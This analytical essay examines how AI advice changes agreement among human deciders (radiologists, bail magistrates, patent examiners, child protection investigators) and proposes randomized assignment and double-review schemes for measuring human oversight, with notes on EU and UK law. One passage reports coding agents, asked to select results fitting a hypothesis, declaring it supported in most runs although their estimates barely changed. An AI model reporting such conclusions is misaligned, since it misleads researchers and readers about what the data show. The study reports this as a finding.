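Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026, first released in 2023), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, had 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays from 324 past patients. Most of the radiologists read some X-rays with an AI's predictions and different ones without them. A group of 33 read the same 60 X-rays in four sessions at least two weeks apart, and another 35 read 50 X-rays without the AI and then again with it. No radiologist read the same X-ray twice under identical conditions, so the data can't cleanly separate occasion noise from pattern noise.

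Agarwal and colleagues used the average opinion of five chest specialists as the correct answer. By this standard, the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its predictions reduced the average gap between the radiologists' estimates and the AI's by 18%, but didn't bring the radiologists closer to the specialists on average. The radiologists did better when the AI gave a condition a very low probability, and worse when its prediction was uncertain. According to Agarwal and colleagues, the radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight. They also treated these predictions as independent of their own readings, although both came from the same X-ray.

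Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, reanalysed the data for 15 possible findings and put the radiologists' accuracy at 90.1% without the AI and 90.6% with it. Less accurate radiologists tended to gain more, which would narrow the differences in skill, but taken alone this relationship could be due to chance (p = 0.052).

These results don't show how much closer the radiologists came to one another. Their average distance from the AI fell from roughly 21 percentage points to 17, so the average gap between two radiologists was at most about 42 points before and 34 after. It could have been much smaller both times.

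Other studies measure agreement directly. In *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children* (Pauling, Laidlow-Singh and colleagues, 2025), seven radiologists looked for fractures in 107 X-ray examinations of children with brittle bone disease. They read every examination without AI, then again with it at least eight weeks later. Their average accuracy rose from 83.4% to 90.7%, although the AI alone was only 74.8% accurate.

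Agreement between pairs of radiologists, measured by kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, rose from 0.52 without the AI to 0.74 with it. These values imply that two radiologists agreed on about 78% of examinations without the AI and 88% with it. For comparison, *CheXthought* (2026), a collection of chest X-rays with multiple readers, reports a kappa of 0.50 among doctors in their second year of postgraduate training and 0.74 among fully trained radiologists.

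Agreement has also risen in some other studies, but not in all:

- In *Improving pediatric hip fracture detection using deep learning*, kappa among five clinicians rose from 0.49 to 0.61. The junior clinicians' accuracy rose from 0.735 to 0.818, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.
- *AI assistance for fetal ultrasound interpretation in a multi-reader study* reports a rise in agreement from 26% to 72%, and in accuracy from 0.689 to 0.900 on the same scale.
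- In *Concurrent AI-human interaction in prostate cancer MRI interpretation*, kappa among six radiologists was 0.58 without AI and 0.57 with it. They gave almost the same scores both times, so the AI had little chance to bring them together.
- *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists* found small increases at three levels of experience, none of them statistically significant.

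Occasion noise makes such changes harder to interpret. In the study by Pauling and colleagues, each radiologist changed their mind about an average of 72 possible fractures between the two rounds, and 22 of those changes were away from the AI's answer. Some of the 50 or so changes towards it would probably have happened without the AI. A control group that read the scans twice without AI would have shown how many, and whether the radiologists improved with practice.

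### Agreeing on the truth or on the same mistake

When a yes-or-no question has a known answer, two readers disagree only if one is right and the other is wrong. It follows that

share of cases they decide differently = 2 × (average error rate − share of cases both get wrong)

Disagreement can therefore fall because readers make fewer mistakes, or because they make more of the same ones. For the children's fractures, the error rate fell from 16.6% to 9.3% of examinations and disagreement fell from about 22% to 12%, so the share of examinations that both radiologists got wrong also fell, from about 5% to 3%. At this level, the radiologists converged mostly on the correct answer. The AI was wrong about 27 examinations, while the average radiologist using it was wrong about 10, so that radiologist must have avoided at least 17 of its errors.

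The share of individual true fractures that radiologists found, however, fell from 79.9% to 77.1%. On average, a radiologist failed to mark 25 true fractures that they had marked in the first round, and the AI had missed 16 of those. The accuracy figures for whole examinations do not show this loss, because an examination with several fractures counts as correct if the radiologist marks just one.

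Averages over all cases mostly reflect cases where the AI is right, so researchers have to look separately at the cases where it is wrong to find out whether readers also follow its mistakes. In the fetal ultrasound study, the AI was wrong in 12% of cases, and readers repeated about 70% of its missed abnormalities and about three quarters of its false alarms. But some readers might have made the same mistakes without the AI.

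*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* compares nine readers' ratings of 20 brain scans with and without AI. On scans where the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers called the scan normal in 63% of readings without the AI and 23% with it. The share fell from 60% to 47% among moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63% among the most experienced. The three groups' results were almost identical without the AI, so its mistakes caused them to diverge. The exact sizes of these changes are uncertain because each group had only 30 readings in each condition.

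Researchers can also include wrong suggestions on purpose. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI. Twelve of the suggestions were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% and 46% correctly. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and the later ones were wrong more often than a hospital would probably accept from a real product. The experiment is therefore better evidence that radiologists can be misled than of how often this happens in practice.

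How many mistakes readers share also seems to depend on when they get the AI's help. He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Tool and Trainer?*, taught 576 medical novices to diagnose lung cancer from CT scans. AI assistance during training made them more accurate, but they shared more errors than novices who got the assistance only while diagnosing. In a second experiment, novices who had used AI on earlier cases shared fewer errors when they later worked alone.

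Many decisions have no objectively correct answer, so researchers can't use an error rate to tell whether people's choices improve when they converge. This was true of most tasks in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), where AI advice made people's choices converge. Choices converged more when the AI raised more objective facts, which suggests that people were partly responding to information.

### Similar cases in Harris County

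Researchers can search court records for similar defendants. Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026) did this in *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*, using 22,361 bail decisions by 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas. They matched cases on recorded facts, giving more weight to important ones such as age and type of offence. Similar cases got the same result 76% of the time from the same magistrate, but about 55% of the time from different magistrates.

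Imperfect matching lowers both figures. In two cases from the study, the charge was the same class of family assault, but the magistrate released only one defendant without money bail because the violence in the other case was worse. The database didn't record that difference. The same-magistrate figure provides a rough way to correct for this. Suppose that replacing a case with its match changes the decision 24% of the time, and that replacing the magistrate independently changes it with probability *d*. If both happen, the two changes cancel out, so

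agreement across magistrates = 0.76 × (1 − d) + 0.24 × d

Setting this equal to 0.55 gives a *d* of about 0.40. Two magistrates would then agree on about 60% of identical files, not 55%.

This correction assumes that matches from another magistrate's caseload are as close as those from the same magistrate's, which may not be true. A model using the facts of a case correctly identified the magistrate who heard it 12.7% of the time, compared with 4.8% by chance, so the magistrates' caseloads differed somewhat. If differences between matched files from different magistrates would by themselves change 35% of decisions, *d* falls to 0.33 and agreement on identical files rises to 67%.

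Manchanda and colleagues also removed about 18% of cases before matching, because no simple model of the magistrate's decisions could predict them. They examined a sample of 100 removed cases and traced all of them to recording errors or missing information. But removing exceptions to a magistrate's usual pattern makes that magistrate look more consistent.

They describe 55% as close to random guessing, which would be true if both outcomes were equally common. But magistrates refused release without money bail in 82.5% of cases, and two magistrates deciding at random at that rate would agree 71% of the time. Agreement of 55% is possible if the matched cases had a more even mix of outcomes than the full caseload, or if magistrates with few cases were much more lenient. Either way, 55% is not a good estimate of agreement about the average defendant. The difference between 76% and 55% is still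 evidence that the magistrate matters, though its size is doubtful.

A court could run this analysis before and after it introduces an algorithm. If the records and the closeness of the matches stayed the same, the change in agreement would be more informative than the level of agreement in either period.

### Simulated patent examiners

Another approach replaces the people with AI models, which can judge the same case any number of times. Jang, Zidny and colleagues (2026), in *The Patent Lottery*, had 14 simulated examiners each decide the same 100 real patent appeals. They defined seven types of examiner by five numerical traits, such as strictness and seniority, and created two slightly different examiners of each type. The most lenient type reached a favourable decision, meaning a grant or a request for amendments, in 99.5% of cases, while the strictest type did so in 7%.

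This spread doesn't measure how much real examiners vary, because the researchers chose which types to include. They told strict examiners to resolve uncertain evidence towards rejection, for example, and set the extreme values to match roughly the 85th to 90th percentile of documented variation. A researcher could get almost any spread by changing the mix of types. The standard deviation between the seven types' favourable rates is about 29 percentage points, but it would be 17 without the most lenient type.

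The simulated examiners also all use the same language model in the main experiment, so they may share mistakes that real examiners wouldn't. The cases are unusual too, because all of them reached an appeal and the researchers deliberately included many in which the appeal board had at least partly reversed the examiner.

At least one simulated examiner reached the same kind of result as the appeal board in 99 of the 100 cases. But when one type of examiner almost always favours the applicant and two others almost never do, nearly every case will have decisions both for and against the applicant.

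Jang and colleagues acknowledge that they built the direction of the strictness effect into their method, which they present as a complement to research on real examiners. The more useful results are those they didn't build in. For example, disagreement was concentrated in the judgment of whether an invention was obvious, and researchers could check this by giving real examiners the same applications.

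### Research teams and coding agents

Comparing AI systems with people who have done the same task avoids some of these problems. In an earlier experiment, 73 research teams used the same data to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues had two AI coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, each do this task 20 times, and compared the agents' work with that of 20 of the human teams (*AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, 2026). The agents worked alone, so the study can't show whether using them makes researchers' analyses more alike.

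Alizadeh and colleagues measured the similarity of two statistical analyses by dividing the number of methodological choices the analyses shared by the number that appeared in either. The median similarity was 0.70 between Codex's analyses, but about 0.45 between Claude Code's and between the human teams'. Using one AI system therefore doesn't necessarily make methods more uniform, though it did with Codex.

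The variation has different sources, however, because repeated runs of one agent are like one person's judgments on different days, whereas the human teams also differed in training and beliefs. Teams that favoured tougher immigration policy found slightly more negative effects of immigration than neutral teams did. When Alizadeh and colleagues told the agents to hold such views, the agents changed some of their methods, but their average estimates stayed almost the same.

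An explicit instruction had a much larger effect on Claude Code's conclusions. By default, Claude Code concluded that the data supported the hypothesis in 2 of 20 runs and Codex did in 3, compared with 8 of the 72 human teams. When the researchers asked the agents to select the results that best fitted the hypothesis, Claude Code supported it in 18 of 20 runs, although its estimates had barely changed, and Codex supported it in 5. If many analysts relied on an agent that responded like Claude Code, one shared instruction could make most of their conclusions agree without making their methods less varied.

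## Randomizing deciders on purpose

Most studies of differences between deciders rely on institutions that happened to assign cases by rotation, shift or booking slot. *Reforming Rotations* (Baron, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) lists criminal judges, bankruptcy judges, prison case managers and parole board members among the officials who get their work this way. Institutions use rotation mainly because it gives everyone about the same amount and kind of work. An institution that rotates cases only for this reason may stop when it finds another way to share them out, and it would then lose its means of learning whether it matters who decides.

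An agency could instead make random assignment a permanent rule and collect the other data that researchers have usually lacked. No agency seems to run the full scheme described below, though most of its parts exist somewhere.

### A scheme for 50 deciders

An agency with 50 deciders might handle 20,000 cases a year, or 400 per decider. Its software groups new cases by office and type, then draws a decider at random from those who are on duty and trained for that type. It can deal out names as if from a shuffled deck, which keeps caseloads equal but makes the next name hard to predict. A fixed rotation is easier to exploit, because a lawyer who knows whose turn is next can time a filing to get that decider.

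The software should record who received each case and who else could have received it. The patent data don't show who else was eligible. If the decider drawn has a conflict of interest, the software should draw again and keep both names.

In a random 5% of cases, or 1,000 a year, the decider enters a decision before the software shows the algorithm's recommendation. The decider then sees the recommendation and makes the final decision. Comparing the two decisions shows how often the recommendation changes a decision, which can't be learned from an ordinary log. If deciders change 6% of these decisions, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 4.5% to 7.5%.

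An agency can learn almost nothing from one year of these cases about how much deciders' rates vary without advice. Each decider has only 20 of them, so chance alone would give the rates a standard deviation of 11 percentage points. To compare the spread in rates with and without advice, the agency needs a crossed design with far more cases of each kind.

Keeping the share small, though, would hardly disturb normal practice. In the earlier example based on Raji and Liu's exposure model, even judges who had the advice hidden completely in one case out of 20 would be almost as responsive to it as judges who always see it (68% against 70%).

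In a random 2% of cases, or 400 a year, a second decider from the same pool decides the same file without knowing the first decision. This takes the work of one extra decider. The software should pick these cases after the first decision, so that nobody takes special care over them. The agency also needs a rule for disagreements, such as sending the case to a third person.

Double review measures agreement directly. If paired deciders agree on 78% of the files, the margin of error is about 4 percentage points. It is a little wider if some deciders disagree with others unusually often, because the same 50 people appear in many pairs.

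The machine learning conference NeurIPS has twice done something similar by sending the same submissions to two separate committees. According to Arbuzov, in both 2014 and 2021, about half of the papers that one committee accepted were rejected by the other. The method suits decisions made from written files. If the first decider held a hearing and the second only reads the file, some of their disagreement will come from what the second didn't hear.

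The agency learns more from these 400 files if both deciders enter a decision before they see the advice and another afterwards. Suppose agreement rises from 70% to 80%, because 14% of the pairs switch to agreeing after seeing the advice and 4% switch to disagreeing. The 95% confidence interval for the rise is roughly 6 to 14 points, which is much more precise than any estimate 400 cases could give of the spread in leniency. The rise may understate the effect of the advice, because people who have already entered a decision may be reluctant to change it.

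For every case, the software logs the recommendation, the version of the algorithm, the decision and a short reason. Many systems ask for a reason only when the decider overrides the recommendation, which makes agreeing quicker. In Kentucky, that may be part of why judges followed the recommendation. Asking for a reason in every case removes this pressure, though deciders may well start pasting in the same sentence each time.

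An outside body, such as a national audit office or a university, should hold the assignment records and publish the results. Otherwise the agency could quietly reassign awkward cases or report whichever measure looks best that year. The outside body would publish the corrected spread with its standard error, the average decision, the caseloads, the agreement rate, the share of decisions that changed after the advice, and the overrides in each direction. The nearest precedent is the US Sentencing Commission's report on judges in 30 cities, which did not correct for sampling error.

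### How many deciders it takes

Suppose the agency wants to know whether the spread fell after it introduced the algorithm. If the true leniencies follow a bell curve, the standard error of an estimated variance is, as before, about

SE = √(2/J) × (σ² + s²)

where J is the number of deciders, σ is the true spread and s² is the sampling variance of one decider's rate. To compare two periods, divide the fall in the variance by its own standard error:

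z = (σ²_before − σ²_after) / √(SE²_before + SE²_after)

With 400 cases per decider and an average rate of 60%, s² is 0.6 × 0.4/400, or 6 squared percentage points. If the true spread falls from 5 points to 3, the standard errors of the estimated variances are 0.2 × (25 + 6) = 6.2 before and 0.2 × (9 + 6) = 3.0 after. The true variance falls by 16, from 25 to 9, so z is 16/√(6.2² + 3.0²), or about 2.3. With unlimited cases, s² would be zero and z would rise only to about 3.0.

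| Deciders | 100 cases each | 400 cases each | Unlimited cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 2.1 |
| 50 | 1.4 | 2.3 | 3.0 |
| 100 | 1.9 | 3.3 | 4.3 |
| 200 | 2.7 | 4.6 | 6.0 |

By the usual standard, an estimate has to reach a z of 1.96 to count as evidence of a change. With an expected z of 2.3, the agency would miss this fall about one time in three, because the actual estimate will vary around its expected value. To have an 80% chance of detecting the fall, the agency would need about 73 deciders with 400 cases each. Detecting a smaller fall, from 5 points to 4, would take about 280 deciders.

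The number of deciders is therefore the main limit. Dividing the same 20,000 cases among 100 people instead of 50 would raise z from 2.3 to 2.7, even though each person's rate would be noisier. An agency can't double its staff for this purpose, but several agencies that use the same algorithm could pool their results.

The formula treats the two periods as independent and the deciders as a sample from a larger population. If the same 50 people serve in both periods and each moves two fifths of the way towards the average, the errors in the two periods partly cancel and z is about 2.9. If the agency only wants to know whether *these* 50 people have become more alike, z is about 3.7 and keeps rising with more cases. The limit applies to the broader claim that the algorithm would have the same effect on other deciders.

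### Giving up the gains from matching

Some deciders are better than others at certain kinds of case, and an agency that assigns cases at random loses the benefit of matching them. Baron and colleagues estimated this loss for child protection investigators in Michigan, who decide whether a child should go into foster care. Local offices there assign each case to the investigator at the top of a list, who then moves to the bottom. The data cover 322,758 investigations by 908 investigators from 2008 to 2016.

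To match investigators with cases, an office first has to know which cases each investigator handles well. Selective labels make this hard to measure, because nobody observes what would have happened at home to a child who was removed. Assigning cases by rotation avoids this problem for comparisons between investigators. In an example from the paper, 2% of the children assigned to one investigator are removed, and 9% stay at home and come to harm. For a colleague, the figures are 3% and 8%.

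Cases were assigned at random, so both investigators started with the same share of children in danger. The colleague removed one more child in every 100, and one fewer child in every 100 came to harm, so both must have removed the same number of children unnecessarily. The office can't tell what that number is, but it can rank the investigators without it. This argument assumes that investigators affect later harm only by deciding whether to remove a child.

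Baron and colleagues then divided the cases by predicted risk, counting the top quarter as high-risk. They found that some investigators had a clear advantage with high-risk cases. For each standard deviation of this advantage, investigators missed 2.0 fewer endangered children per 100 high-risk cases and unnecessarily removed 2.3 fewer. The investigators with this advantage did slightly worse than others with low-risk cases.

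Giving these investigators all the high-risk cases would punish them for being good at their jobs. In a survey, investigators said on average that they would take 3.6 low-risk cases to avoid one high-risk case. Those who happened to get an above-median share of high-risk cases had a 54% higher risk of leaving. Baron and colleagues therefore designed a system of trades. Everyone starts with an equal share of both types and says how many low-risk cases one high-risk case is worth to them. The office then offers each investigator individual exchange rates, under which those who do well with high-risk cases must take on more low-risk cases to give one up. Anyone can keep the original share. Each new case goes to the investigator furthest behind their target for that type.

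In a simulation, this system reduced unnecessary removals by 14% and missed cases by 1.5%, and no investigator ended up much worse off. An earlier version of the paper, *Mechanism Reform* (2024), put the reduction in unnecessary removals at 11%. The percentage is less certain than the estimate of about 1,000 fewer unnecessary removals, because the baseline has to be extrapolated. Still, these are large gains from reassigning cases among the same investigators. The system assumes that the office knows investigators' preferences only from what they report. If it knew the preferences exactly, unnecessary removals would fall by 39%.

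Permanent rotation would seriously harm some families. But the office could only find this out because it had been rotating cases. If it had assigned cases by investigators' reputations from the start, it could not have distinguished a skilled investigator from one with easy cases. Estimates of investigators' skill also go out of date, and introducing an algorithm could make this happen faster. An investigator who used to misjudge high-risk families might judge them well with a risk score on the screen, but an office that no longer assigned that person such families would not find out.

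The conflict is less sharp than it looks, because the proposed system still ignores everything about a case except its risk group. Investigators may get very different numbers of high-risk cases, but which of those cases each one gets is as good as random. Baron and colleagues point out in a footnote that their method of comparing investigators would therefore still work after the reform. An agency could estimate the spread within each risk group and average the results with fixed weights.

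This fails for anyone whose target for one type is zero, since the system would never send them such a case. The agency could guarantee everyone a minimum of each type. Twenty cases a year would give only a rough estimate of one person's rate, but would be enough to detect a big change after a few years. Baron and colleagues find larger gains in Michigan's biggest counties, where there are more people to trade with. Those counties' offices can also measure a spread best, so they have the most to lose from either extreme.

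### Advice withheld, disagreement faked

Under the scheme, deciders always see the advice before the decision becomes final. When someone's liberty or safety is at stake, the main objection to delaying the advice is therefore that deciders may stick with their first answer. If the advice would normally change 6% of decisions, and entering a decision first halves that, 30 of the 1,000 people in the sample would get a different decision than they otherwise would have. Whether this harms them depends on how good the advice is.

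Fully withholding a tool, as in a crossed design, is harder to defend once there is evidence that it works. Few agencies would want to keep hiding a score that reduced injuries, as the one in the child protection trial did. Withholding the Dane County printout seems to have done defendants little harm, but before a trial nobody knows whether withholding a tool will be harmful.

Deciders may also change their behaviour once they know that someone is measuring their independence. The crudest way to look independent is to override at random. If a decider reverses a share *q* of all decisions this way, a leniency of p becomes

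p(1 − 2q) + q

If everyone reverses 5% of decisions at random, the spread shrinks by a tenth, from 5 points to 4.5, because random reversals pull every rate towards 50%. Agreement in the double reviews would also drop, for example from 80% to 74%. If the override rate rose while agreement fell and outcomes didn't improve, that would be a strong hint that people were overriding for show.

A decider who always overrides in the same direction is harder to catch, because this does widen the spread. The best protection is to give nobody a reason to do it, so the spread shouldn't be a target or affect anyone's pay. For the same reason, the outside body should publish figures for groups of deciders, not for named people. Naming people would also give politicians a list of outliers, which Legomsky feared they would use against asylum adjudicators.

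A small office has too few deciders to estimate the spread among them on its own. An office with three deciders provides only two independent comparisons, but these add up across offices, so 25 offices of three provide about as much information as one office of 51. An office with a single decider contributes nothing unless it exchanges cases with others. Sweden's employment service holds its first meetings remotely, so it can draw caseworkers from a much larger pool. Where offices can't share caseworkers this way, the outside body should publish only pooled results, because each person in an office of three could make a good guess at the other two's results.

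### What the law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, according to the current text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it, and disregard or reverse its output. These requirements concern what people are able to do, so a system could comply even if nobody ever overrode it, and the article doesn't require anyone to check whether anyone does.

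These rules don't apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include public benefits and the courts, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. According to the law firm Cooley, the amendment took effect on 27 July 2026. Systems in use before those dates are mostly exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

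Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, already restricts decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, connects Article 22 to an €825 million fine for Uber. The Spanish regulator's *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions* quotes EU guidelines from 2018, under which an organisation can't avoid the rule by "fabricating human involvement". If someone routinely applies automatic results "without any actual influence on the result", the decision still counts as solely automated.

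The scheme would provide evidence on whether deciders influence decisions. If deciders changed none of their 1,000 first answers after seeing the advice, and those answers often differed from the recommendation, the agency would have a good case that its people matter. If they switched to the recommendation nearly every time, the agency would have trouble making that case.

The UK's rules on meaningful human involvement are now in Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR, and the ICO's draft guidance on them dates from March 2026. The ICO will use the guidance to inform a statutory code, according to *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026). Its *AdTech 3.0* (2026) report still described the guidance as forthcoming on 13 November. The draft calls for a person to be involved in every decision, so spot checks aren't enough, as the law firm Burges Salmon points out. The agency therefore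 couldn't rely on its double reviews to make the other 98% of decisions lawful.

The ICO has also found that human involvement can differ within a single process. Its work on recruitment describes hiring managers who weigh up the successful candidates' scores, profiles and answers but reject others with a click because an automated score was low. An average over all candidates would hide this difference, so an agency should report the share of decisions that change after advice separately for favourable and unfavourable recommendations.

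No rule in the EU or the UK seems to require an agency to measure how much its deciders influence results. Guidance came closer in 2019, when the ICO wanted risk reports to flag reviewers who routinely agreed with a system and couldn't show that they had assessed its output, according to the law blog Data Protection Report (2019). That is a sensible reason to look into a reviewer, though agreement alone is weak evidence of deference, as the Dane County trial shows.

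The closest match is the European Data Protection Supervisor's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), which is voluntary and meant for EU institutions. It includes testing people periodically without the system, having more than one person independently review high-stakes decisions, and documenting how often they agree. It also includes recording and analysing all overrides, auditing a sample of the logs (10%, for example) and commissioning an independent audit. An institution that did all this would have most of the raw data the scheme needs.

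The EDPS checklist recommends rotating people between tasks to keep them alert, but that doesn't assign cases at random. Without random assignment, a reviewer who overrides twice as often as a colleague may simply get harder cases. The checklist also suggests override frequency as a performance indicator. A high rate would suggest active oversight, but the EDPS also warns that a system needing frequent intervention is deficient and shouldn't be in use. The ICO's *What is ADM?* (2026) lists less variability between human decision-makers among the benefits of automation. A regulator with that view might welcome a drop in variability without asking what caused it.

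| Part of the scheme | Already in use | Closest official text | Still a proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | Many courts, Michigan's child protection offices | None found | Keeping it so that human influence stays measurable |
| Deciding before seeing the advice | The Swiss employment trial, for predictions | EDPS: test people without the system | A permanent random share of real cases |
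| Double review | NeurIPS, as an experiment | EDPS: independent review of high-stakes decisions. AI Act: two people must confirm a remote biometric identification, with exceptions | Random selection, to estimate agreement |
| Logs with reasons | Sweden, for some overrides | EDPS: record all overrides. ICO draft: record how and when people were involved | Reasons for agreement as well |
| Outside publication | US Sentencing Commission, uncorrected | EDPS: independent audit | Corrected spreads every year |

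The European Commission could fill some of these gaps without new legislation. The Digital Omnibus provides for Commission guidelines on applying Article 14 and on the duties of organisations that use high-risk systems. These guidelines could recommend that agencies with enough deciders assign cases at random and report the results in a standard way. *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* argues that oversight needs a continuous and rigorous assessment of whether human control is effective, though random assignment is only one of many possible forms of assessment.
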